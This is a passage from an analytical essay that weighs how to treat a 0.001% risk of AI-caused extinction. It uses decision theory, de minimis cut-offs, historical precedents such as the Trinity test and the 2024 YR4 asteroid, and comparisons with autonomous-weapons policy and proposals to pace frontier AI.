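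### Why refusing every small risk reduction fails

Tarsney's 2023 paper gives a separate reason not to dismiss small probabilities entirely. He points out that most real decisions involve small changes in probability. Voting slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning, and work on existential risk slightly changes humanity's chance of surviving. Someone who dislikes fanaticism might therefore adopt the rule that a large enough certain benefit is always better than a small enough change in the probability of a much larger one.

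Suppose she applies this rule to changes of 1 in 100,000. Imagine 100,000 equally likely situations. In each, the world starts with 100,001 units of value. She accepts a trade that adds one unit in every situation but removes 100,001 units in one of them. By her rule this is an improvement, because the gain is certain and the disaster has only a 0.001% chance.

She then accepts the same trade for the second situation, the third and so on. After 100,000 trades, she has gained 100,000 units and lost 100,001 in each situation. She is certain to be one unit worse off, although she considered every trade an improvement.

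To keep the rule, she would have to accept circular preferences. Tarsney doesn't rule this out, since a circle of 100,000 steps is much harder to exploit than one of three. But he prefers a middle position in which people need not be fanatics or follow the opposite rule. They can leave some pairs of options unranked and let their earlier choices limit their later ones. Such a person could accept many of the trades above but would have to stop before the last one. However, this position gives very little guidance about any single choice, including whether to reduce a 0.001% risk today.

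### What this means for a risk of 0.001%

The comparison that counts only people alive today doesn't require fanaticism. It multiplies a single probability, 1 in 100,000, by a fixed loss of 8.3 billion lives, which gives 83,000 expected deaths. Someone who rejects fanaticism by ignoring any probability below one in a trillion can still count all 83,000. The probability in Bostrom's argument about space settlement is 10¹⁹ times smaller.

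Someone who compares risks by expected deaths has to treat a 0.001% chance of 8.3 billion deaths as just as bad as 83,000 certain deaths. A person could object that 1 in 100,000 is already small enough to ignore, or that certain deaths deserve more weight than possible ones. Both objections concern ordinary risks, so people can debate them without deciding how to handle Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes a wildly improbable promise of an enormous payoff.

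Comparisons that include future generations depend on a second probability, the chance that humanity's future will be so large if it avoids an AI catastrophe. The table multiplies the two probabilities, using figures from the estimates of future lives.

| What extinction would destroy | Chance of that future if humanity survives | Probability of losing it to AI | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
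| 8.3 billion present lives | Not needed | 1 in 100,000 | 83,000 |
| 10¹⁴ lives on Earth | Assumed certain | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 10¹⁶ lives in a very safe future | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 billion |
| 10³⁶ lives across the Milky Way | 0.01% | 1 in a billion | 10²⁷ |

None of these rows requires fanaticism either. Fanaticism is the view that, however small a probability is, some outcome is large enough that this chance of it is better than a sure good. Each row uses only a particular number of lives, so a person could accept all four rows and still think that value stops rising at 10⁴⁰ lives.

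But the bottom row works much like the mugging. Its expected value is 10¹⁸ times as large as those of the two rows above it because the number of lives increases by a far larger factor than the probability decreases. If someone described an even larger future with an even lower probability, that would dominate the result instead. Anyone who always lets the largest scenario decide the comparison is reasoning as a fanatic would, and needs an answer to the objections above.

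Someone who rejects that way of reasoning can drop the bottom row, and either of the two rows above it still gives an expected loss of a billion lives, far above the high estimate for autonomous weapons. Those two rows depend mainly on claims about population and later dangers, not on extremely small probabilities. A donor deciding where to send $1 million faces far smaller probabilities, because her money would remove only a tiny part of the risk. Her choice is therefore much more likely to depend on whether fanaticism is true.

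## Is one in 100,000 small enough to ignore?

Engineers and regulators already work to reduce risks of 1 in 100,000 and lower. Some philosophers would treat very small probabilities as zero, partly to avoid fanaticism, but most of the cut-offs they have proposed are well below 1 in 100,000. The main exception is a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, which would exclude a single 1 in 100,000 risk but not one that recurs every year until 2100.

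### Everyday and regulated risks

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a 0.001% risk of extinction exposes each person to ten micromorts. About 60 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or about 20 micromorts per person per day. Ten micromorts is therefore about the average person's risk of dying from any cause in the next 12 hours. It is also about a month's risk of dying in a car crash, if the lifetime risk is 1 in 100, the figure in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*.

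Airlines take risks of this size seriously. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance that it fails during a four-hour flight is about 0.001%. Airliners are still designed to land with one engine out, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators. Few passengers would call this training a waste, even though fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally because an engine failed, and any single session removes only a small part of that risk.

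*Some thoughts on fanaticism* warns against reading too much into such habits. Someone who always wears a seatbelt may be guarding against the 1 in 100 lifetime risk, without caring much about the tiny risk on any one journey. On that view, a one-off 0.001% risk might not deserve attention, but the same risk repeated every year would, because it adds up to 0.07% by 2100.

Regulators are often stricter than drivers. American agencies frequently treat an added risk as negligible, or *de minimis*, if it is below one in a million over a 70-year lifetime, according to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*. A risk of one in 100,000 over a lifetime is ten times that level, and the same risk in each of 70 years adds up to 700 times that level.

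British risk limits for nuclear waste are even closer to the assumed figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to a disposal site had to stay below 1 in 100,000 per year. Operators also had to keep looking for improvements until the risk was below 1 in a million per year. An AI industry that exposed everyone to a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction each year would be at the upper limit for a waste site.

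### The asteroid that reached 1 in 91,000

In February 2025 astronomers gave the all-clear for the asteroid 2024 YR4, whose chance of hitting the Earth had fallen to about 0.001%. They had first observed it two months earlier. By late January the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sends out a notification, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

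The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object that size or larger. Within days it had fallen to 0.004%, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) found no significant potential for an impact in the next century. On 26 February it was 0.0011%, or 1 in 91,000, according to The Weather Network's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 now poses no significant threat to Earth* (2025).

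A rise in the impact probability followed by a sudden fall is normal for an asteroid that is going to miss. Astronomers start with a wide range of possible positions, and each observation narrows it. The Earth takes up a growing share of the range as it narrows, so the probability rises until an observation rules out the Earth's position and the probability drops sharply.

This all-clear is a poor precedent for ignoring a 0.001% risk of extinction, because the asteroid was only about 60 metres wide. It could have caused serious local damage but would not have ended civilisation, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat*. Astronomers lower the hazard rating to zero once the chance of impact is below 1 in 1,000, but only for objects less than about 100 metres across.

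Astronomers also kept watching the asteroid, which still had a chance of hitting the Moon. That chance later rose to 4.3%, and NASA (2026) ruled out an impact only after new observations by the James Webb Space Telescope. More data will usually push an asteroid estimate of 0.001% towards zero, but no such data exist for AI.

Governments have acted on much smaller probabilities for the largest asteroids. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) gives an average chance of 1 in 1.5 million per century that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth, which is a fifteenth of one in 100,000. Astronomers have searched at least 99% of the sky for such asteroids.

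### The Trinity test and particle colliders

Before Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. He said the calculated figure was slightly lower.

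By that standard, a 0.001% risk would have been more than three times the acceptable limit, even during a world war. Buck quoted Compton as saying it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Compton's limit as one in three million, nine times stricter, but Kent and Nautilus both give three in a million.

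Compton's figure is poor evidence of the real danger. The physicists' report contained no probability, and Hans Bethe, a leading figure in the work, thought Compton had invented the number. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a letter in which Bethe wrote that ignition was "simply impossible". But if Buck's account is accurate, Compton thought he could accept a risk of three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

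The argument about acceptable risk was more explicit for particle colliders. Physicists who reviewed the New York collider used the survival of the Moon to put an upper limit on the chance that it would destroy the Earth. On one set of cautious assumptions, the first version of their review gave a limit of 1 in 10,000 over ten years, which they said left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed that description. Their revised calculation gave a limit of 1 in 100,000.

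Kent points out that even the revised limit allows 60,000 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. He argues that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so a catastrophe risk with the same expected toll should be no more acceptable. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a safety panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The figure of 83,000 expected deaths for AI comes from the same multiplication.

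Kent also derives a much stricter limit from the rules for nuclear waste. If it is unacceptable to have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people, then the limit for killing a billion times as many people should be a billion times lower, or 10⁻¹⁵ per year. An annual AI risk of 0.001% would be ten billion times too high. However, the waste rule limits the risk to each exposed person, and Kent converts it into a limit on total expected deaths. As a limit on individual risk, the rule would allow an extinction risk of up to one in a million per year.

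The colliders are not a precedent for accepting a real 0.001% risk either, because the physicists ultimately argued that there was no danger. An upper limit on the risk is compatible with no risk at all. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe, and the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles from the LHC, a later European collider.

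### Treating small probabilities as zero

The idea of ignoring very small probabilities is almost as old as the St Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the game, thought that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". The French naturalist Buffon set the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, because sensible people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37, because he thought nobody worried about that difference.

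The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that in cases such as Pascal's mugging, people who maximise expected utility will very probably ruin themselves for nothing. He ignores probabilities below about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, but lets each person choose a different cut-off within reason. Nicholas Smith defends a weaker view in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, arguing that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to.

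Any particular cutoff is hard to justify. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, discuss proposed cutoffs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion. They cite the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% larger. Peterson's solution was a vague boundary, like the one between short and tall people.

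Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague boundary has to depend on how many people are at risk. If each of 100 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, probably nobody will die. In an imaginary world of 10²⁰ people, about 100 million would die if each person had a 1 in a trillion chance of dying.

Another proposal is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. Ord estimates the natural risk of extinction at 1 in 10,000 per century, so a 1 in 100,000 risk from AI would be small enough to ignore. But some natural risks, such as radon gas in homes, are worth reducing, and the risk from AI would add to the natural risk of extinction.

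A strict rule also ignores improvements that have no downside. Suppose two playground paints are identical except that one has a tiny chance of causing cancer in children with a rare condition. If that chance is below the cut-off, the rule ranks the paints as equally good, although the safer one is plainly better. Using small probabilities to break ties fixes this example, but Kosonen shows that similar mistakes occur in more complicated cases.

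A very low cut-off leaves most of the original problem unsolved. Someone who adopts Monton's cut-off of 1 in 2 quadrillion would still have to give up any certain benefit for a slightly higher chance than that of a large enough prize. A higher cut-off excludes more of these gambles, but also more of the risks that engineers and regulators rightly work on.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues for ignoring tiny probabilities when the evidence for them is weak. A probability of 1 in a trillion does deserve more trust if it comes from years of asteroid tracking than if somebody made it up. But weak evidence justifies adjusting an estimate, not rounding it down to zero.

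Some people defend *de minimis* rules only as a way to save time. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to two critics, Aven and Seif, who consider the rules useful in practice. This defence is reasonable for an agency that has to screen thousands of chemicals, but much weaker for a danger that people have already singled out for study, because ignoring it saves little effort.

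### Cutting a risk into pieces

Suppose AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the roughly 27,000 days that remain. The chance of extinction on any particular day is then about 1 in 27 million. Someone who ignores outcomes less likely than one in a million could ignore extinction on every one of those days, and so ignore the entire 1 in 1,000 risk.

Pruss (2022) gives a simpler example. A player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some enormous number, with every result equally likely. Under the rule, the player would ignore every result because each is so improbable, yet the game is obviously worth playing.

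One repair is to ignore outcomes only until their total probability reaches the cut-off. But Pruss objects that this doesn't settle which outcomes to ignore, and starting with the largest prizes gives a different answer from starting with the smallest. Another repair is to group together all outcomes that are equally good. That doesn't solve the problem in the extinction example, because extinction on a Tuesday and extinction on the following Wednesday would kill slightly different numbers of people. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that every version of discounting depends in this way on how people divide up the possibilities.

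### When everyone ignores the same risk

Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and the chance that the falling bullet hits any particular person is negligible. If each person ignores that chance, the shot seems good for everyone, but it will probably injure somebody. In a crowd of 100,000 where each person has a 0.001% chance of being the one victim, someone is certain to be injured.

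Regulators face the same problem when they examine risks one at a time. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe a danger that is negligible in each town but almost certain to kill someone somewhere in the country. The National Academies make a similar point about drinking water. Learning that no single chemical in the water had an annual cancer risk above 1 in 10 million would be little comfort if there were hundreds of such chemicals.

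Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a regulator would have to apply the cut-off to the whole population over time, including the effects of chemicals not yet introduced. No regulator could do this, so the rule either permits near-certain deaths or becomes unusable.

Autonomous weapons could be excluded in this way more easily than AI catastrophe. Spread across everyone alive, the middle estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 extra deaths a year is a risk of 0.1 to 1.2 micromorts per person, compared with ten from a 0.001% annual risk of extinction. A rule that ignored risks below 1 in 200,000 per person (five micromorts) would therefore exclude the weapons but not the catastrophe. In Ukraine, the same estimate comes to between 7 and 71 micromorts per person, so the rule would count the weapons there.

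Extinction risk grows with the number of sources, but not with the number of people exposed, because extinction would either kill everyone or not happen at all. If 1,000 AI systems each posed an independent 0.001% risk of extinction, the total risk would be about 1%, even though every developer could call its own share negligible.

Ignoring small chances can also stop people from preventing a disaster. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of deflecting it. Together they would almost certainly succeed. If every operator ignores the chance that her own system will work, nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

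Kosonen considers letting each operator look at what all of them could achieve together. This would save the Earth, but it oddly implies that an operator should fire if there are thousands of other systems but not if hers is the only one, even when her own chance of hitting the asteroid is the same.

### Ignoring only the extremes

Kosonen considers tail discounting more plausible than simply ignoring improbable outcomes. Under tail discounting, a person ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't change their order, so a risk can't be made negligible by treating each day it could happen as a separate outcome.

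Whether a 0.001% risk of extinction counts under this rule depends on how likely worse outcomes are. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, and someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the future will contain so much suffering that extinction would have been better. Extinction is then not among the very worst outcomes, so its 0.001% chance counts in full. But if she measures outcomes only by the deaths of people now alive, nothing is worse than extinction, so it falls within the worst 1 in 10,000 and she ignores it.

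Kosonen argues on this basis that discounting does not undermine longtermism. She admits that some people would find the rule unsatisfying, because it can still count the kind of improbable outcome they wanted to ignore. They could instead rank the differences an action might make. Preventing extinction would then be an extreme gain, and they would ignore it because it is so improbable.

Tail discounting can also lead people to pay to keep something they already own. Kosonen, arguing against a closely related rule, gives an example with two lottery tickets. Ticket A pays a huge prize for guessing all seven numbers, and ticket B pays a modest one for guessing at least five. Suppose A's chance of winning is below the cut-off and B's is above it. A woman who owns B learns that if she gets five numbers right, she will be able to swap it for A. She knows that she would then accept, because A's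 chance would no longer be negligible. But today she considers A worthless, so she pays to cancel the offer and keep B.

A similar conflict could arise over AI. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that researchers will discover evidence that the risk of extinction is 1%, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Today's risk is then 1 in 100,000. Someone who uses Buffon's cut-off would refuse to pay for any preparation now, although she knows that if the evidence appeared, she would take the danger seriously and wish she had prepared.

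Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, proposes replacing the probability threshold with a form of risk that does not depend on probability, so that people may ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis*, reject this version too. Smith's approach would also be difficult to apply to advanced AI, because nobody yet knows what its normal behaviour would be.

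### Which cut-offs exclude 0.001%?

The table compares three probabilities with the main cut-offs. If 1 in 100,000 is the total risk until 2100, the average annual risk is about 1 in 7.4 million. If 1 in 100,000 is the risk in every year, the total risk until 2100 is about 1 in 1,350.

| Cut-off | 1 in 7.4 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
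| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Ignore | Count | Count |
| American regulators: 1 in a million | Ignore | Count | Count |
| Lowest in Lundgren and Stefánsson: 1 in a trillion | Count | Count | Count |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count | Count | Count |

Of the five cut-offs, only Buffon's excludes a total risk of 0.001% until 2100, and none excludes a risk of 0.001% per year over that period. Condorcet's comes close to excluding the total risk of 0.001%, which is only about 45% above it. Monton's is so low that a person would have to divide the period until 2100 into tenths of a second for each interval's share of that total risk to fall below it.

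The first column shows how much the answer depends on the period over which the risk is measured. Under three of the cut-offs, someone could ignore one year's share of the risk, but under two of those three they would have to count the total. The regulators avoid this problem by using a fixed period of 70 years. Buffon and Condorcet based their numbers on the risk of dying in a single day, which is far too short for judging extinction. If humanity were certain to die out by 2100 and every day were equally likely to be the last, the chance on any one day would be about 1 in 27,000, and Buffon's rule would let us ignore it.

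## What can extra effort change about either risk?

How much good extra money or work does depends on marginal risk reduction, the change in probability it brings about. The danger with the larger expected loss therefore isn't always the one where extra effort does the most good. If AI has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction, a modest success against autonomous weapons could save more people now alive than a modest success in AI safety. If the chance is 1%, AI safety work saves more unless it achieves almost nothing.

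### Two programmes at the same price

Suppose two programmes cost the same. One would cut a 0.001% risk of extinction by a hundredth, to 0.00099%. The other would prevent 2% of the deaths from autonomous weapons, which would otherwise kill an expected 100,000 people over the same period. (On the middle estimate for these weapons, that takes between 10 and 100 years.) The expected number of lives saved is:

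AI programme: 8.3 billion × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 830

Weapons programme: 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000

The weapons programme saves 2.4 times as many people, mostly because it solves twice as large a share of its problem. Changing any one input by a factor of 2.4 could reverse the ranking.

| Input | Value in the example | The AI programme saves more if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction | 0.001% | above 0.0024% |
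| Share of that risk removed | 1% | above 2.4% |
| Expected deaths from weapons | 100,000 | below 41,500 |
| Share of those deaths prevented | 2% | below 0.83% |
| Price of the AI programme, compared with the other | 100% | below 41.5% |

The risk of extinction is the input most likely to be wrong by that much. If 0.001% is the risk in each year and the programmes run for ten years, the total risk is about 0.01% and the AI programme saves 8,300 people. If the risk is instead 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate for the century, the AI programme saves about 315,000 people and would match the weapons programme by removing only one part in 16,000 of the risk.

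Counting future generations also reverses the ranking, even on pessimistic assumptions. If the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, the AI programme saves 5,000 lives in expectation, a hundredth of the 500,000 at stake.

The two percentages in the table are harder to estimate than they look. If the weapons programme works, researchers might eventually see the effect in casualty figures, although wars differ so much that a 2% change would be hard to detect. Nobody could learn the AI programme's effect from the outcome, because humanity would almost certainly survive whether the programme removed 1% of the risk, 10% or none.

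### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare charitable causes often split the value of extra money into three factors. Multiplied together, they give the number of lives that an extra dollar saves:

- **Scale:** the number of lives saved by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability:** the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve.
- **Neglectedness:** the percentage by which one extra dollar increases the resources.

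In the example, the scale (lives saved by solving 1% of the problem) is 830 for AI and 1,000 for weapons. Now suppose that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of either problem, and that AI safety already receives $100 million a year but autonomous weapons only $10 million (both budgets are invented). An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for AI and saves 830 × 0.1 × 1 = 83 lives. For weapons it is a 10% increase and saves 1,000 × 0.1 × 10 = 1,000 lives. If the budgets were swapped, the same money would save 830 lives through AI safety or 100 through work on weapons.

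When the two problems are equally tractable, extra money saves more lives in AI safety than in weapons work only if the AI safety budget is less than 83% of the weapons budget. If the risk of extinction is 1% instead of 0.001%, the AI safety budget could be up to 830 times the weapons budget.

Neglectedness is a useful clue to how much extra effort can achieve, because the first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest opportunities. Another survey for large asteroids, for example, would achieve much less than the first one did. But a field may also be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it. The formula also works badly for all-or-nothing goals, such as a treaty campaign that may achieve almost nothing until it wins the last vote it needs.

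### Can work on a likely catastrophe still be a Pascal's mugging?

Some people dismiss AI safety work as a Pascal's mugging, after the thought experiment in which a stranger promises a vast reward in exchange for a wallet. The usual reply is that AI catastrophe is far too likely for the comparison to hold. According to an argument from April 2026, both sides are wrong because the probability that matters is the chance that one's own effort averts the catastrophe.

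In the argument's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make it land heads in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the toss. Similarly, a 50% risk from AI would not show that any particular person could reduce it.

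This is correct, but the size of the risk still limits how much extra effort can reduce it. If AI has a 0.001% chance of causing extinction, even someone who could eliminate the danger entirely would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction.

Real contributions would be much smaller. Suppose 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together remove a tenth of the risk.

| Risk of extinction | Reduction by all 10,000 people | Each person's share | Expected lives saved per career |
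|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 percentage point | 1 in a million | 8,300 |
| 0.001% | 0.0001 percentage points | 1 in 10 billion | 0.83 |

A career in AI safety looks like an excellent choice if the probability of AI catastrophe is 10%. But if it is 0.001%, a person could do more good for people alive today by donating $4,000 for bednets, which saves about one life.

According to the April argument, an individual's chance of averting catastrophe is high enough that trying to do so isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone can reach a president or the head of an AI company through about four introductions. One supporter added that legislators are easy to meet and often already suspicious of large technology companies.

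The point about introductions is weak, because nearly everyone else is just as close to the same few leaders, including people who want the opposite policy. If all 8.3 billion people had equal influence, each would have a tiny share. A better reason for optimism is that very few people try to influence either risk. A researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used safety method, or an official who drafts a law, has far more influence than the average person.

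Voting seems to be a similar case. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. The vote then has an expected value of $30,000, and few people would call this a case of Pascal's mugging. Searching for a breakthrough in cancer treatment is another long shot that most people admire.

Critics replied that neither comparison is close. Democracy depends on most people voting, so a vote helps sustain the system even when it doesn't decide the result. Cancer researchers produce real advances every year, whereas people in AI safety find it harder to make a difference and to know whether they have. These are good reasons to be less confident about AI safety work, but they don't show that the chance of success is as small as in the mugging.

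Another objection is that many tiny chances can add up to a large one, as with the asteroid defence systems in Kosonen's example, but this assumes that the chances are largely independent. If the stranger in the alley is a fraud, 10,000 wallets are no more use than one. Similarly, hiring more people in AI safety won't help much if they all rely on the same mistaken idea.

We also have to subtract the chance of doing harm. Many people in the field believe that some respected projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which ones. Someone with a one in a million chance of averting catastrophe and a 0.9 in a million chance of causing it lowers the risk by only one in 10 million on balance. If she can't tell which chance is larger, she has no reason to expect her work to reduce the risk.

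The argument applies mainly to individuals. For the United States government, a high risk is almost enough reason to act, because a government can pass laws and pay thousands of researchers. Even some critics accept that individuals should consider how much difference they can make, and decline to donate because they already think that difference is too small.

### What the 2026 Geneva conference achieved

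Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons had their biggest test at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. This treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers.

Most participating governments wanted binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports another count by the coalition, with 130 countries in favour and about a dozen opposed. That count must include countries outside the 128-member convention.

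The opponents included some of the countries that matter most. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes how Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia also argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Israel was also reluctant to accept binding rules.

The convention's member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The final compromise gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an international agreement on autonomous weapons. The states postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

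UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026, and the Red Cross had called for binding rules within a year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A mandate to write a text is some progress after more than ten years of discussion, but the same countries can still block binding rules in 2028, and nothing in the compromise gives them a reason to change their minds.

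The Geneva talks require consensus, so opponents can block a binding agreement whether 98 or 120 states favour it. Campaigning to win over one more sympathetic country therefore adds almost nothing to the chance of an agreement there. Persuading the United States or Russia would help a great deal, but is much harder.

Campaigners could urge frustrated governments to move the issue of autonomous weapons to another forum, as Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, does in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). Governments changed forums to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, so a ban on autonomous weapons made this way might not bind the largest armies either.

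### How many deaths could a treaty prevent?

Suppose extra campaigning raises the chance of a binding treaty by five percentage points, and the treaty would prevent 10% of deaths from autonomous weapons. The campaign then prevents 0.5% of those deaths in expectation, or 500 of the 100,000. That is fewer than the 830 deaths the AI programme prevents. To prevent 2%, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a treaty by 20 points, which seems unlikely after the Geneva talks.

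Even 10% may be too high an estimate for a treaty that Russia refuses to join, since armies are developing these weapons fastest in the war in Ukraine. Armed groups could also ignore it. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that, unlike nuclear weapons, some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even make. But a treaty could discourage manufacturers and make it harder for governments, including those that never sign, to justify using the weapons.

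The wording of a ban would matter too. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". Without "or in practice", the ban might not have covered the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, which Ukrainian investigators say was looking for objects such as propane tanks.

A treaty of this kind would not cover most drone deaths. According to the UN, drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but people were still choosing the targets. Someone who mainly wants to save civilians from drones might therefore achieve more by working to end a war or stop the supply of drones to one side than by campaigning against autonomous weapons.

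### Proposals to slow down frontier AI

For advanced AI, the most prominent proposals of 2026 aim to slow the development of the most capable models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being a fixed chance of disaster. If so, the risk is at least partly tractable, though this alone doesn't establish how much a given measure would reduce it.

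In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The heads of several rival companies supported the call. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put independent evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He does not support a general pause.

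There is some evidence that companies will slow down voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in the November essay. But one delay doesn't show that companies would keep waiting if a competitor were about to overtake them.

Several of the companies that build the most advanced AI have asked for limits on it, whereas the major military powers have mostly resisted limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Pacing AI development therefore looks easier to achieve than a weapons agreement, at least among American companies. But a law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere, and Amodei himself warns that authoritarian governments may take the lead if careful companies don't build AI.

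The main objection is about who would be in control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed every developer equally could protect its lead. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

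These are good reasons to let independent officials write and enforce the rules. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a slowdown would reduce the risk, because a policy can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer.

Others think the company is doing too little. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute published a statement by prominent figures condemning Anthropic for racing to develop AI that can build its own successors. If most of the danger comes from developing such AI, waiting two or three months between models may not be enough.

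### What would a 60 to 90 day wait be worth?

Nobody has measured how much safer a delay would make AI, but a simple model can illustrate what the answer depends on. Suppose the whole risk of extinction comes from one step between two AI models, which normally takes a year. Suppose also that the risk is inversely proportional to the time available for safety work, so that twice the time means half the risk. Waiting an extra 60 days then cuts the risk by 14%, and waiting an extra 90 days cuts it by 20%.

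If the original risk is 0.001%, the wait saves between 12,000 and 16,000 expected lives. Campaigning that raised the chance of such a law by ten percentage points would save a tenth of that, or 1,200 to 1,600, fewer than the 2,000 from the weapons programme. If the original risk is 1%, the same campaign would save more than a million.

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so delaying it would also mean that some people die waiting for cures. Roughly 10 million people die every 60 days. At a risk of 0.001%, waiting would lead to more deaths than it prevented if the delayed AI could have prevented just over 0.1% of those 10 million deaths. At a risk of 1%, waiting would prevent more deaths than it led to even if AI could have prevented all 10 million.

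This comparison counts only people alive today and assumes medical progress slows by as much as the AI does. Researchers could keep using existing models during the wait, which would reduce the harm from the delay. The result still shows why a person who believes the risk is 0.001% might oppose a slowdown but support precautions that don't delay a release, such as some outside testing.

### How much effort does each problem already get?

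Budgets are hard to compare fairly because some organisations work on both problems. The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff, who campaign against autonomous weapons and for limits on advanced AI, and also work on biotechnology and nuclear weapons, so the full staff count can't be assigned to either problem.

AI companies do much of the safety work themselves. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public. Given Anthropic's size, this probably involves many more people than the institute employs. But the risks he lists include cyberattacks and economic disruption, so only part of the work is relevant to extinction.

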